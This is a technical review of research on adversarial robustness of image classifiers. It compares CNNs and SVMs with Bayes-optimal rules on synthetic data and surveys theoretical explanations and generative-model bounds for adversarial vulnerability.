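Han and Rubinstein trained SVMs to separate the MNIST digits 3 and 4. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.5 cut the share of 3s that a gradient attack could turn into 4s from 100% to 5.3%, while accuracy stayed above 99%. They then attacked SVMs trained with γ = 0.5 to recognise all ten digits. The standard attack succeeded on about 24% of the images, and a new version that minimises the ratio of the two highest class scores succeeded on all of them.

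The attack's changes were also small. The absolute pixel changes added up to about 18 on average, compared with about 20 for a linear SVM under the same attack. The RBF SVMs had seemed robust only because they were tested with a weak attack, and by this measure they were no harder to fool than the linear ones.

Richardson and Weiss chose the highest γ that still gave high accuracy, the setting where this problem is most likely. Their result may still be right. Han and Rubinstein stopped each attack after 30 steps, used a different norm, and devised a method that does not work for two-class tasks. But the evidence that the RBF SVM is robust is much weaker than the evidence that the optimal classifier is.

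### Inputs that survived

After the attack, the RBF SVM still labelled between 4% and 26% of the images correctly, depending on the task. The search must have failed on these images, since an attacker with no limit on the size of the change can always turn an image into one that the SVM labels differently.

The reported means exclude these images because Richardson and Weiss averaged only over successful attacks on correctly labelled images. If the excluded images were harder to flip, the means understate the SVM's robustness. But if the search failed because it got stuck on a flat part of the score, the excluded images could be as easy to flip as any others.

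Some of the images classified correctly after the attack may have been misclassified before it. On one task, the CNN's accuracy fell from 98% to 2%, as if the attack had flipped every prediction, including the 2% that were wrong to begin with. If the same thing happened to the SVM, the attack actually failed on between 2% and 22% of images.

The RBF SVM also made more errors on unaltered faces. Its accuracy averaged 95% over the twelve face tasks and fell to 86% for brown hair, where the CNN reached 99% and the optimal classifier 100%. All its face accuracies are even percentages, which suggests that each test used only 50 images. In that case, 86% corresponds to seven errors, and the true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower.

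On faces, the RBF SVM seems to have gained robustness partly by giving up accuracy. It did better on digits, where it made no errors on unaltered images. In the two digit tasks in the table, its mean perturbation was about 90% of the optimal classifier's.

These doubts affect Richardson and Weiss's claim that an existing learning method can find an accurate and robust rule from the same training data, but not the main finding about the CNN, because the optimal classifier alone proves that such a rule exists.

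### Small networks and imposed symmetry

The CNNs were small by current standards, and all came from one family of designs. One vulnerable network is enough to show that high accuracy on symmetric data does not guarantee robustness, but showing that standard training fails in general would require testing a wider range of networks. Larger or differently built networks might do better on the same images.

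Richardson and Weiss set the noise by hand to make the optimal classifier robust, and adding an outlier component to each class made it fragile. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the data permit robustness, but it cannot show whether real photographs permit it, since that depends on unknown noise levels. Mixtures with the fitted noise levels and no outliers would have been a more natural middle case, but the paper reports results only for the two modified versions.

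Imposed symmetry may also favour the RBF SVM. When the noise is small and equal, the optimal rule picks the class whose sheet is nearer in ℓ2, and the RBF kernel compares images by exactly this distance. A method that depends on distances between images starts with an advantage here that it might not have on other data. (Richardson and Weiss also tested the three kinds of classifier on real images, with similar results for robustness.)

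Even so, the results on the symmetric datasets challenge an influential explanation of adversarial vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks are vulnerable because real data contain features that predict the class but are easy to alter. They built a dataset designed to lack such features, and networks trained on it were robust. But Richardson and Weiss found that CNNs were vulnerable on the symmetric datasets, even though, by their analysis, the data distribution did not make vulnerability unavoidable.

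### Zeros and sixes with a transferred attack

Javanmard and Mehrabi, in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, used the same fitting code to study how often an input lies close to the optimal classifier's boundary. Their measure, the boundary risk, is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly but that an attacker with budget ε can make it mislabel. It equals the adversarial risk minus the ordinary error rate.

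The researchers fitted one mixture to the MNIST zeros and another to the sixes, with one or ten components each, and varied the number of factors. They kept the fitted noise levels, which were extremely small. From each pair of mixtures they generated 5,000 images and trained a neural network on 4,000 of them. They then computed attacks against this network for the other 1,000 images and gave the altered images to the optimal classifier.

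With a budget of ε = 12, the boundary risk fell to about zero as the number of factors decreased. Javanmard and Mehrabi also attacked one randomly chosen image of a six from each of three models with ten components, raising the budget until the optimal classifier misclassified it. The budget needed was 22.6 for the model with one factor, 11 for ten factors and 7 for 100 factors.

The direction of this trend makes sense because a sheet with more dimensions generally passes closer to any given image, which brings the sheets of the two classes closer together. But the perturbations are far too large to be minimal. Two MNIST digits typically differ by a length of about 10, so an attacker allowed a perturbation of length 12 could often replace a six with a complete zero. Richardson and Weiss attacked the optimal classifier directly and needed a mean perturbation of only 2.98 for the same pair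 of digits, although their mixtures had more components and a fixed noise level.

The difference arises because the attack follows the gradients of the neural network, which need not point toward the optimal boundary. The measured boundary risk is therefore only a lower bound, and a value near zero at ε = 12 mostly shows that the attack transferred poorly. To find out how many inputs lie near the optimal boundary, Javanmard and Mehrabi would have had to attack the optimal classifier, whose likelihoods and gradients they could compute from the mixtures they had fitted.

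### Later work with modern networks

No one appears to have used a modern architecture to repeat Richardson and Weiss's comparison. Their paper has had little follow-up. In July 2026, the Hebrew University's page for the paper listed eight Scopus citations.

The closest later studies measure other things. Ko and colleagues tested vision transformers with SynBench, which measures distances between features rather than changes to an image. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, 2021) describes a way to compute the exact Bayes error for realistic synthetic images. Only some of the leading classifiers of the time came very close to the optimal accuracy. This comparison covers errors on unaltered images, and Richardson and Weiss's CNNs already classified their own unaltered images almost perfectly.

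*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies the robustness of a simplified transformer that receives labelled examples as part of its input and adapts to each new task without changing its weights. One theorem shows that a single such network, with enough layers, can approach the lowest possible adversarial risk on every task in a family of Gaussian problems as the number of examples grows. The data lack the structure of images, and the theorem concerns what the network can represent.

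Adversarial training has also changed since TRADES. The robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested include transformers trained for 300 epochs with strong data augmentation, a much more intensive procedure than any used in the synthetic-face experiments. It is unknown how close such networks would come to the optimal classifier on the symmetric datasets.

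## What proofs say about networks trained on known distributions

On the symmetric faces, convolutional networks fell well short of the optimal classifier, and they still fell short when trained on a million images. On the concentric spheres, training moved a quadratic network away from a perfect solution. Several groups have tried to explain such failures by taking a simple distribution that permits a robust classifier and proving what a trained network computes instead. The most developed of these results concern clustered data.

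### A hundred clusters

One example distribution has 100 clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Fifty clusters belong to class 1 and fifty to class 2. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. Any two centres are √2 apart, and the noise is small and equal across clusters, so the optimal rule picks the class of the nearest centre. An attacker must change an input by about 0.71 to flip the rule's answer.

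Let tₖ be the component of an input along centre k. At the first centre, t₁ is 1 and all the others are 0. A network could add the components for each class and pick the class with the larger total. Random noise makes this rule err about once in 10²³ inputs. But an attacker can lower each of the fifty class 1 components by 0.01 and raise each of the fifty class 2 components by the same amount. Both totals are then 0.5, and the change has a length of only 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

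Min and Vidal (2024) show in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that, for K clusters, this averaging rule fails under perturbations of length about 1/√K, whereas a rule that detects each cluster separately can withstand perturbations of length up to √2/2. The second length is √(K/2) times the first, or about 7 times for 100 clusters.

### Small weights and large margins

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, trace this kind of fragility to a general property of training. Their network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and it learns by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual logistic loss, the weights keep growing once the network fits the training data well enough. Earlier theorems show that the direction of the weights then approaches a solution of the first-order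 conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, f is the network's output, and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, but in a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with maximising that distance.

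Three ways to classify the hundred clusters illustrate the conflict. Each gives a score of exactly +1 or −1 at every cluster centre. Sums with a ± sign use plus for class 1 clusters and minus for class 2.

| Rule | Score | Smallest ½‖θ‖² | Change needed at a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | ReLU(class 1 total) − ReLU(class 2 total) | 14 | 0.10 |
| One unit per cluster | Σ ± ReLU(tₖ) | 100 | 0.14 |
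| One unit per cluster, with a threshold | Σ ± ReLU(2tₖ − 1) | 224 | at least 0.50 |

The most fragile rule has by far the smallest weights. Using one unit per cluster helps little without a threshold, because at any centre the other 99 units are close to activating, and an attacker can activate fifty of them at once. With the threshold, a change shorter than 0.5 cannot activate any of them. Vardi and colleagues use the second and third rules to introduce their proof. In their version, the centres have length √d in d dimensions. A change of length 2.8 is enough to affect the second rule, while the third requires a change of length √d/2, which is 50 when d = 10,000.

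A solution of the first-order conditions may not be the true minimum, so comparing the totals doesn't show which network training will produce. Vardi and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that every solution is fragile. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from training points to new inputs, and *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the course of training itself. The table gives the lengths for inputs or centres of length √d and classes of similar size.

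| Result | Data | Network and training | Trained network flips at | A robust network withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | m nearly orthogonal training points | Two layers, any width, infinite time | order √(d/m) | order √d |
| Frei and colleagues | k Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal centres | Two layers, any width, infinite time | order √(d/k) | √d/8 |
| Li and colleagues | k Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres | Two layers, the second fixed; finite time; tiny initial weights | order √(d/k) | order √d |

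In all three results, a single direction works against almost every input. It is the sum of the class 1 centres minus the sum of the class 2 centres, except in the first result, which uses the training points instead of the centres. An attacker subtracts a small multiple of this direction from class 1 inputs and adds one to class 2 inputs. Because the direction depends only on the data, it also works against every network that training might produce. Attacks on real networks often transfer from one network to another in the same way.

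More data does not help in the setting of Frei and colleagues. Their theorem requires ln²(d) training points per cluster, about 85 at d = 10,000, and holds until the number of points grows faster than any power of d.

### How far the clustered results reach

Frei and colleagues' proof has strict conditions, which limit the number of clusters according to the noise and the overlap between centres. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, their inequality requires about 1.4 million dimensions for two clusters. If the standard deviation is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, a dataset of 128 × 128 colour images could have up to 111 clusters.

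The theorem also assumes infinite training time. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues had to raise the learning rate steadily and train until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond where training ordinarily stops. The networks then behaved as predicted even where the theorem doesn't apply. With up to d^1.5 random training points in d dimensions, for d as large as 1,000, a single small perturbation flipped the classification of every point whose score was close to the minimum. These points made up at least 92% of the data. Results were nearly the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000 units.

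Li and colleagues avoid the infinite limit. They prove that after a finite number of steps, each hidden unit's weights are close to a multiple of the summed centres for its class, as Min and Vidal had conjectured, but their proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰. In their synthetic test, the units still learned averages with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, which is well outside that range.

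Richardson and Weiss's digit experiments give a rough test of how well the formula carries over to images. Each task involved two digits, each with a mixture of 25 components, for a total of 50. With 50 orthogonal clusters, an averaging rule would be five times easier to flip than the optimal one, but the measured ratios for the convolutional networks were only 1.4 and 1.6. The comparison is loose because the components for one digit resemble each other and their centres are far from orthogonal, and because none of the theorems covers convolutional networks.

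### Changing the activation or the labels

Min and Vidal propose changing the network slightly by raising each ReLU unit's output to a power p and dividing the result by ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹, where w is the unit's weight vector. For an input of length 1, an active unit then outputs ‖w‖ cosᵖ θ, where θ is the angle between the input and w.

In the example, an averaged unit has a cosine of 0.14 with each of its fifty centres, which becomes 0.003 when cubed. The averaging rule therefore needs much larger weights to reach a score of 1. With p = 3, its smallest ½‖θ‖² rises from 14 to 707, while the total for one unit per cluster stays at 100. With p = 2, both totals are 100. The cubed rule also needs no threshold, because cubing makes the attacker's many small changes of 0.01 negligible. Like the optimal rule, it withstands any change up to about 0.71.

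Min and Vidal's argument concerns the start of training, when the weights are tiny and mainly change direction. Every cluster that activates an ordinary ReLU unit pulls on it equally, so the unit turns toward the average of those clusters. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the squared cosine of the cluster's angle to the unit. A cluster with a cosine of 0.6 therefore pulls four times as hard as one with 0.3, and the unit tends to turn toward the closer cluster. They prove such results only for this early phase and for a training set that consists of the exact cluster centres. They conjecture that training then ends at the cubed rule, and support this with experiments on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions.

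They also trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits. Higher powers made these networks more robust and slightly more accurate. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues keep the same activation but change the labels. They prove that if each training input is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent learns the cluster centres separately, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. Cluster labels alone don't guarantee this robustness. They also construct a network that labels the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile, so robustness depends on which solution gradient descent tends to find.

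Experiments with ResNet18, a standard convolutional design, tested the idea on deeper networks. Networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either the ten original classes or the same classes merged into two. On the two-class task, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust. The synthetic faces would allow a closer test, because the component that produced each image is known.

### Feature compression

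In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare networks directly with an optimal rule and derive a gap that grows with the input's dimension. In their main linear model, an input is x = Az, where z has d entries, each +1 or −1, and A is a d × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The label is the last entry of z.

As a hand-picked two-dimensional example, let the columns of A be (10, 0) and (3, 1). The inputs are (13, 1) and (−7, 1) in one class, and (7, −1) and (−13, −1) in the other. Gao and colleagues assume that the network is linear and its score for each class is exactly +1 or −1 at every input. The only linear score with these values is plus or minus the second coordinate, so a change of length 1 brings any input to the boundary. If inputs are instead classified by the nearest of the four points, the required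 change is 3.16, half the distance from (13, 1) to (7, −1).

The second column is (3, 1), and switching the label moves an input by twice this column. The network responds only to the part of the second column that is perpendicular to the first. That part has length 1, while the full column has length 3.16. Gao and colleagues call this loss "feature compression".

In d dimensions, the last column is about √d long, but the length of its part perpendicular to all the other columns is the absolute value of a single Gaussian number, about 0.8 on average. At d = 10,000, an attacker can therefore flip the network's classification with a change of about 0.8, although the last column is about 100 long. The nearest input of the other class is always at least a fixed multiple of √d away, so the nearest-point rule's advantage grows in proportion to √d.

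Two features of the model limit what this says about training. The exact scores are an assumption, not something that Gao and colleagues derive from gradient descent. And in the two-dimensional case, no straight boundary can stay farther than 1 from all four points, so the gap there comes from using a linear rule at all, much as it did for the linear SVM on synthetic faces. (As before, the nearest-point rule is the unique Bayes optimum only with a little equal noise.)

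For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues compare two paths along which the network's score changes by the same amount. The first goes straight to the nearest input of the other class, and the second follows the gradient. If the gradient has a similar size along both, the second path is about cos θ times as long as the first, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the straight path. In the example with a hundred clusters, cos θ is 0.14 for the averaging rule, and 0.14 × 0.71 gives the 0.10 found earlier. The formula describes the fragility correctly but doesn't explain why training would produce a gradient at that angle. Gao and colleagues get a gap of order √d by treating the gradients as random directions.

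Their experiments check the geometry in low dimensions. They trained a linear network 50 times with d = 12, and 20 runs reached perfect training accuracy. In 18 of these, the weights pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, and the average compression was 0.36 against a predicted 0.33. But one of the first ten accurate networks in their table had weights in a quite different direction and a ratio of 0.78 against a predicted 0.07, so perfect accuracy doesn't require the fragile solution. For a ReLU network with d = 17, attacks needed about 15% of the last column's length, which matched the measured cosine.

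The same team's short conference version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), has a more cautious title that fits this evidence better.

### Directions outside the data

Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and training may do little to control how a network responds to changes in the unused directions. Consider a linear classifier whose first input value is +1 or −1, according to the class, while 10,000 other values are always zero. Gradient descent never changes the weights on the zero values. If these weights start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the vector they form has a length of about 10. When the first weight reaches 1, an input is only about 0.1 from the decision boundary, compared with 1 if the other weights were zero.

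The problem shrinks as the first weight grows, and at a weight of 100 the distance is 0.995. But with the logistic loss and a step size of 1, the weight grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so reaching 100 would take about 10⁴³ steps. Starting the unused weights a hundred times smaller would solve the problem at once.

Melamed and colleagues studied leftover weights of this kind in 2023. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that these weights become irrelevant when training converges, and propose a source of vulnerability that remains. In their model, each of k clusters varies in d directions of a D-dimensional space and has its own fixed random shift, with standard deviation τ in every coordinate. The network has two layers and trains for infinite time, as in the work of Frei and colleagues. Training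 builds the shifts into the weights, and since every input in a cluster has the same shift, the weights outside the d directions act like extra bias terms. An attacker can then change the score by moving an input in directions that carry no information beyond the shift.

For such attacks, Haldar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the required ℓ2 length of order d/√(k(D − d)τ²). The bound falls as the gap D − d grows, but their assumptions require τ² to shrink at least as fast as d/D. At the largest shift allowed, the bound levels off near √(d/k), the same order as for clusters without a dimension gap. The corresponding ℓ∞ bound goes to zero, but the ℓ∞ distance to the optimal boundary also goes to zero at about the same rate, because the shifts spread the difference between clusters over all D values. Vanishing changes per pixel therefore do not show a growing gap between the network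 and the optimum in this model.

A cleaner test uses MNIST digits with a plain grey border. A border three pixels wide raises the number of values from 784 to 1,156 but adds no information, so a good classifier could ignore it. Haldar and colleagues found that as the border widened, shorter ℓ2 perturbations could fool convolutional networks, until the required length levelled off. In their simulations, smaller starting weights or weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved robustness only slightly.

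### Too few examples

In all these explanations, the fragility comes from the training method or the network, but too little training data can also produce a fragile classifier when a robust one exists. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two spherical Gaussians with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. A linear classifier whose weights are a single training example multiplied by its label errs on about 0.3% of new inputs. Its weights are mostly noise, though, and an attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.25 can exploit every noisy entry, raising the error rate to about 70%. The ℓ2 distance from a typical input to the learned boundary is 16, compared with 100 to the optimal one.

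Averaging more examples cancels the noise. With nine examples, the same attack succeeds on fewer than one input in 10,000.

Schmidt and colleagues show that no other learning method can do much better. If the noise grows like d^(1/4), one example is enough to learn an accurate rule in any dimension d. Robustness to changes of ε per value requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer, every method has an expected adversarial risk of nearly 50%, averaged over random choices of the means. The proof holds for any type of network and any length of training.

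The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern slightly more often than not. The number of examples a linear rule needs to become robust here grows almost in proportion to d. But a rule that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and it can be accurate and robust after a single example. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to networks greatly reduced the number of training digits they needed for robustness.

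On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with 87% of unaltered test images. The large gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images suggests that a shortage of data was part of the problem.

A shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the synthetic faces. For an image with 49,152 values, √d is only 222, so a million examples would be far more than enough in the Gaussian model. Mixtures with many curved sheets may need more, and no proof establishes how many. But the lack of improvement up to a million images also counts against this explanation. Frei and colleagues' theorem predicts that lack of improvement, although for much simpler data and networks.

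## Estimates from generative models fitted to images

The mixtures that generate the synthetic faces have densities we can compute exactly, but their images are blurry. Other generative models produce much more realistic images, but their densities are hard or impossible to compute. For example, a generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which is a function g that turns a list of random numbers z into an image g(z). We can draw any number of images from the generator, but we have no formula for the density at a particular image.

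Without densities, we can't compute the Bayes-optimal classifier or the distance to its boundary. We can still estimate limits on robustness, because the random numbers in z, called latent variables, usually have a standard Gaussian distribution. If small changes to z make only small changes to the image, we can use properties of the Gaussian to derive limits for the images. These limits apply to photographs only to the extent that the generator imitates them well.

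### From a Gaussian to a ceiling

The main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. Take any region A of the latent space with probability ν(A), and let A_r be the region after it grows by r in every direction. Then

ν(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(A)) + r).

Half-spaces grow the least and give equality, which Dobriban and colleagues also used for two Gaussian classes. The number of latent dimensions does not appear in the inequality.

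Suppose the generator has a smoothness constant L, meaning that ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′. Let A contain the latent vectors whose images a classifier gets wrong. Any latent vector within ε/L of A can move into A, and its image then changes by at most ε. An attacker with budget ε can therefore cause an error on every image whose latent vector is that close:

adversarial risk ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(error rate) + ε/L).

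For an error rate of 5%, Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. When ε = L, adding 1 gives −0.645, and Φ(−0.645) is 26%. A classifier that gets at least 5% of the unaltered images wrong therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 74%. When ε = 2L, the maximum is 36%.

The ceiling depends heavily on the error rate. At ε = L, it is 98% for an error rate of 0.1%. A classifier with no errors has no ceiling, because the argument, like the spherical-cap bound, relies on existing errors.

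### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a limit that also covers perfect classifiers, because they count prediction changes instead of errors. They assume that one smooth generator produces the images of all classes. A classifier then divides the whole latent space among its labels, and every latent vector near a dividing surface produces an image near a change of label. The share of images that a change of length η can flip is at least

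Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − Φ(aᵢ)],

where Φ(aᵢ) is the share of images with a label other than i.

With two equally common labels, at least 68% of images lie within L of a change of label, and at least 95% lie within 2L. With ten equally common labels, at least 89% lie within L. Whether L is a small change depends on the scale of the images. A latent vector with 100 entries has a length of about 10. If the images are scaled to the same typical length and L = 1, a change of 2L is about a fifth of an image's length.

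A classifier that cuts the latent space in half with a flat surface can reach this limit. More complicated divisions can be much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard of unit cells in 100 dimensions, where more than 99% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of a change of label, compared with 4% for the flat cut.

A variant of the theorem covers attacks that transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images and no label covers more than 49% of images, then at least 81% of images each have a perturbation of length at most 2L that changes both classifiers' labels.

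### Changes that stay on the distribution

These proofs cover only changes that turn one generated image into another. Attackers can normally alter pixels freely, so the smallest unrestricted change that fools the classifier is never larger than the smallest one that yields another generated image, and it may be much smaller. But Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier can be modified so that the two differ in size by at most a factor of two.

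The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, then applies the original classifier. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance s, producing an image y. The generated image nearest to y is at most s from y, since x is itself a generated image at that distance, so it is at most 2s from x. If the original classifier withstands on-distribution changes up to a length r, the modified one withstands any change shorter than r/2. Both classifiers give every generated image the same label.

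Another theorem allows for an imperfect generator. Let δ be the smallest average distance that images have to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. With ten equally common labels, the average minimal perturbation on real images is at most 0.47L + δ. δ could be large, because it is at least the average distance from a real photograph to the nearest image the generator can produce.

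The experiments use only generated images and make no such allowance. Fawzi and colleagues trained two GANs, each with 100 latent variables, one on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and the other on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ℓ2 length of perturbation that is enough to change the label of a quarter of the generated images, as a percentage of the typical length of an image.

| Data and classifier | Error rate | Ceiling | On-distribution changes | Unrestricted changes |
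|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 11% | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 10% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Even for on-distribution changes, the upper bound is more than ten times the measured length. Much of this gap probably comes from the smoothness assumption, which treats the generator as if it stretched every direction as much as the one it stretches most. When the researchers instead measured changes to the latent vector, which removes that assumption, the upper bound was about 2.5 times the measured length for SVHN and four to six times for CIFAR-10.

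The last two columns give better evidence that more robust classifiers exist, because comparing them does not require a smoothness constant. For the VGG network, on-distribution changes were about 21 times as large as unrestricted ones. By the factor-of-two theorem, the modified version of this network would withstand unrestricted changes about ten times as large as the original does, and it would label all generated images the same way. For the adversarially trained network, the gain would be only about twofold. These estimates assume that the attack found close to the smallest on-distribution changes, but finding the nearest generated image is hard.

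The theorem also applies to human observers. If people misread an image only after large changes, as most work on robustness assumes, then a very smooth generator with many latent dimensions cannot describe natural images. Fawzi and colleagues suggest using a different generating function for each class.

### One generator per class

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a conditional generator, which receives a class label along with z and so acts as a separate generator for each class. The classes no longer have to meet anywhere, so a perfect, robust classifier may exist.

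The quantity they want to bound is the intrinsic robustness of a family F of classifiers:

intrinsic robustness = 1 − the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier in F.

Here F contains only classifiers whose error rate is at or above a set minimum. An attack must meet the error-region criterion, so changing the prediction is not enough. Zhang and colleagues apply the isoperimetric inequality to each class separately and add up the risks.

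Separate generators for each class can be smoother because images within a class vary less. Zhang and colleagues estimated a smoothness constant of 27 for a GAN trained on all MNIST digits together, and constants between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4 in a conditional GAN. They describe Fawzi and colleagues' limit as vacuous for the first GAN at changes up to length 3. This is true of the simplified formulas, but by the full sum above, with ten equally common labels, changes of length 3 can flip at least 18% of the images.

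A harder test used BigGAN, a conditional generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN generated 60,000 images from ten classes, which were reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Convolutional networks were trained on 50,000 of these images with two kinds of adversarial training. The table compares the ceiling with the best trained network, using a minimum error rate of 1.5% for digits and 15% for the ImageNet classes.

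| ℓ2 budget | Digits: ceiling | Digits: best network | ImageNet classes: ceiling | ImageNet classes: best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 27.8% |

At ε = 2, the best network on the ImageNet classes is 33 points below the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier theoretical claims that adversarial examples are inevitable do not apply to real image distributions. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that this particular argument for inevitability is far too weak to explain the networks' errors under attack.

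### How informative the ceiling is

The ceiling is high because ε is small compared with the smoothness constant. At ε = 2 their ratio is only about 0.13, compared with 1 in the worked example. A classifier with a 15% error rate is limited to 85% accuracy even without an attack. The isoperimetric argument lowers that limit by only about three points, while the best network lost 34 points under attack.

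A classifier can be far below such a ceiling even if no better classifier exists. If the same constant applied to larger changes, the ceiling would fall to 50% only at a budget of about 16. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that length alters each value by about 0.28 on average, enough to make many images hard to recognise. A ceiling that remains high for such large changes gives little information about the true limit for small ones.

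The ceiling also depends on the minimum error rate. The published figures for the ImageNet classes fit the version of the theorem that assumes an error rate of at least 15% in every class. If only the overall rate has to be 15%, a classifier could misclassify all of one class and half of another, and the same argument gives a ceiling of about 84.6%. Classifiers with fewer errors have higher ceilings, and the best possible rule for these generated images may make almost no errors.

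The smoothness constants are also estimates. For each class, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 latent vectors and 2,000 random neighbours of each. They recorded the largest ratio of image change to latent change around each vector, then used a value near the top of these 1,000 maxima as the estimate. Random sampling misses the worst directions, as they acknowledge. Suppose a generator stretches one of 100 latent directions tenfold and leaves the others unchanged. Its true constant is 10, but even the largest of two million random ratios would typically be below 5.

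If the estimate of L is too small, ε/L is too large, and the calculated ceiling can be lower than the true one. For the ImageNet classes at ε = 2, the calculated ceiling is too low by at most about three points, because the ceiling cannot exceed 85%. Correcting this error would slightly widen the gap between the ceiling and the trained networks, making the ceiling even less informative.

Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the true limit more closely by attacking the networks with on-distribution changes. They proved that, under the error-region criterion, intrinsic robustness equals the best possible robustness to such changes. They did so by constructing, for any classifier, another that makes the same errors on generated images and none elsewhere. A network's robustness to on-distribution attacks is therefore a lower bound on intrinsic robustness.

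The measured lower bounds were much higher than the networks' ordinary robustness, and for the ImageNet classes they came fairly close to the upper bound. They are more direct evidence of room for improvement than the upper bound alone, but measuring them requires a difficult search through the latent space. If the search missed successful changes, the supposed lower bounds are too high. The proof also assumes that every image outside the generated distribution has a true label, which a classifier could in principle match. If success instead means changing the prediction, the only guarantee is Fawzi and colleagues' factor of two.

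### Diffusion models as approximate Bayes classifiers

Diffusion models can also approximate an unknown distribution. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses one to build an image classifier rather than to derive an upper bound. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise added to images at various levels. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

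Their method adds random noise e to an input x at many noise levels t, producing noisy images xₜ. For each class y, the network predicts the noise on the assumption that the image belongs to y. The classifier picks the class with the smallest average prediction error. This approximates Bayes' rule because, up to a small constant,

log p(x | y) ≥ −E[ wₜ ‖predicted noise(xₜ, t, y) − e‖² ],

where wₜ is a weight for each noise level. If the two sides were equal for all classes, and the classes were equally common, the method would be the Bayes-optimal classifier for the distribution that the diffusion model has learned.

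Chen and colleagues also derive an "optimal diffusion classifier". They ask which noise predictions would give the lowest possible loss on a finite set of images, and they find an exact formula. The score for class y becomes

−E[ (αₜ/σₜ²) ‖Σᵢ sᵢ (x − xᵢ)‖² ],

where the xᵢ are the images of class y in the set, αₜ and σₜ describe the strength of the image and of the noise at level t, and the weights sᵢ add up to 1. When there is little noise, almost all the weight falls on the image nearest to x. The classifier then compares x with the nearest image of each class, like the nearest-mean rule for spherical mixtures, with every photograph serving as a mean.

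On CIFAR-10, this classifier had 100% robust accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and ℓ2 changes of 0.5. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that accurate density estimates lead to robust classification. But the set in the formula includes the test images with their correct labels.

An unaltered test image is therefore at distance zero from an image of its own class. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so the stored original is still the nearest image unless an image of another class lies within about 3.5 of it. Photographs of different classes are rarely that similar, and this mostly explains the perfect robustness. Without the test images, the formula would have to classify new photographs by their pixel-by-pixel similarity to the training images, which is a poor way to recognise objects.

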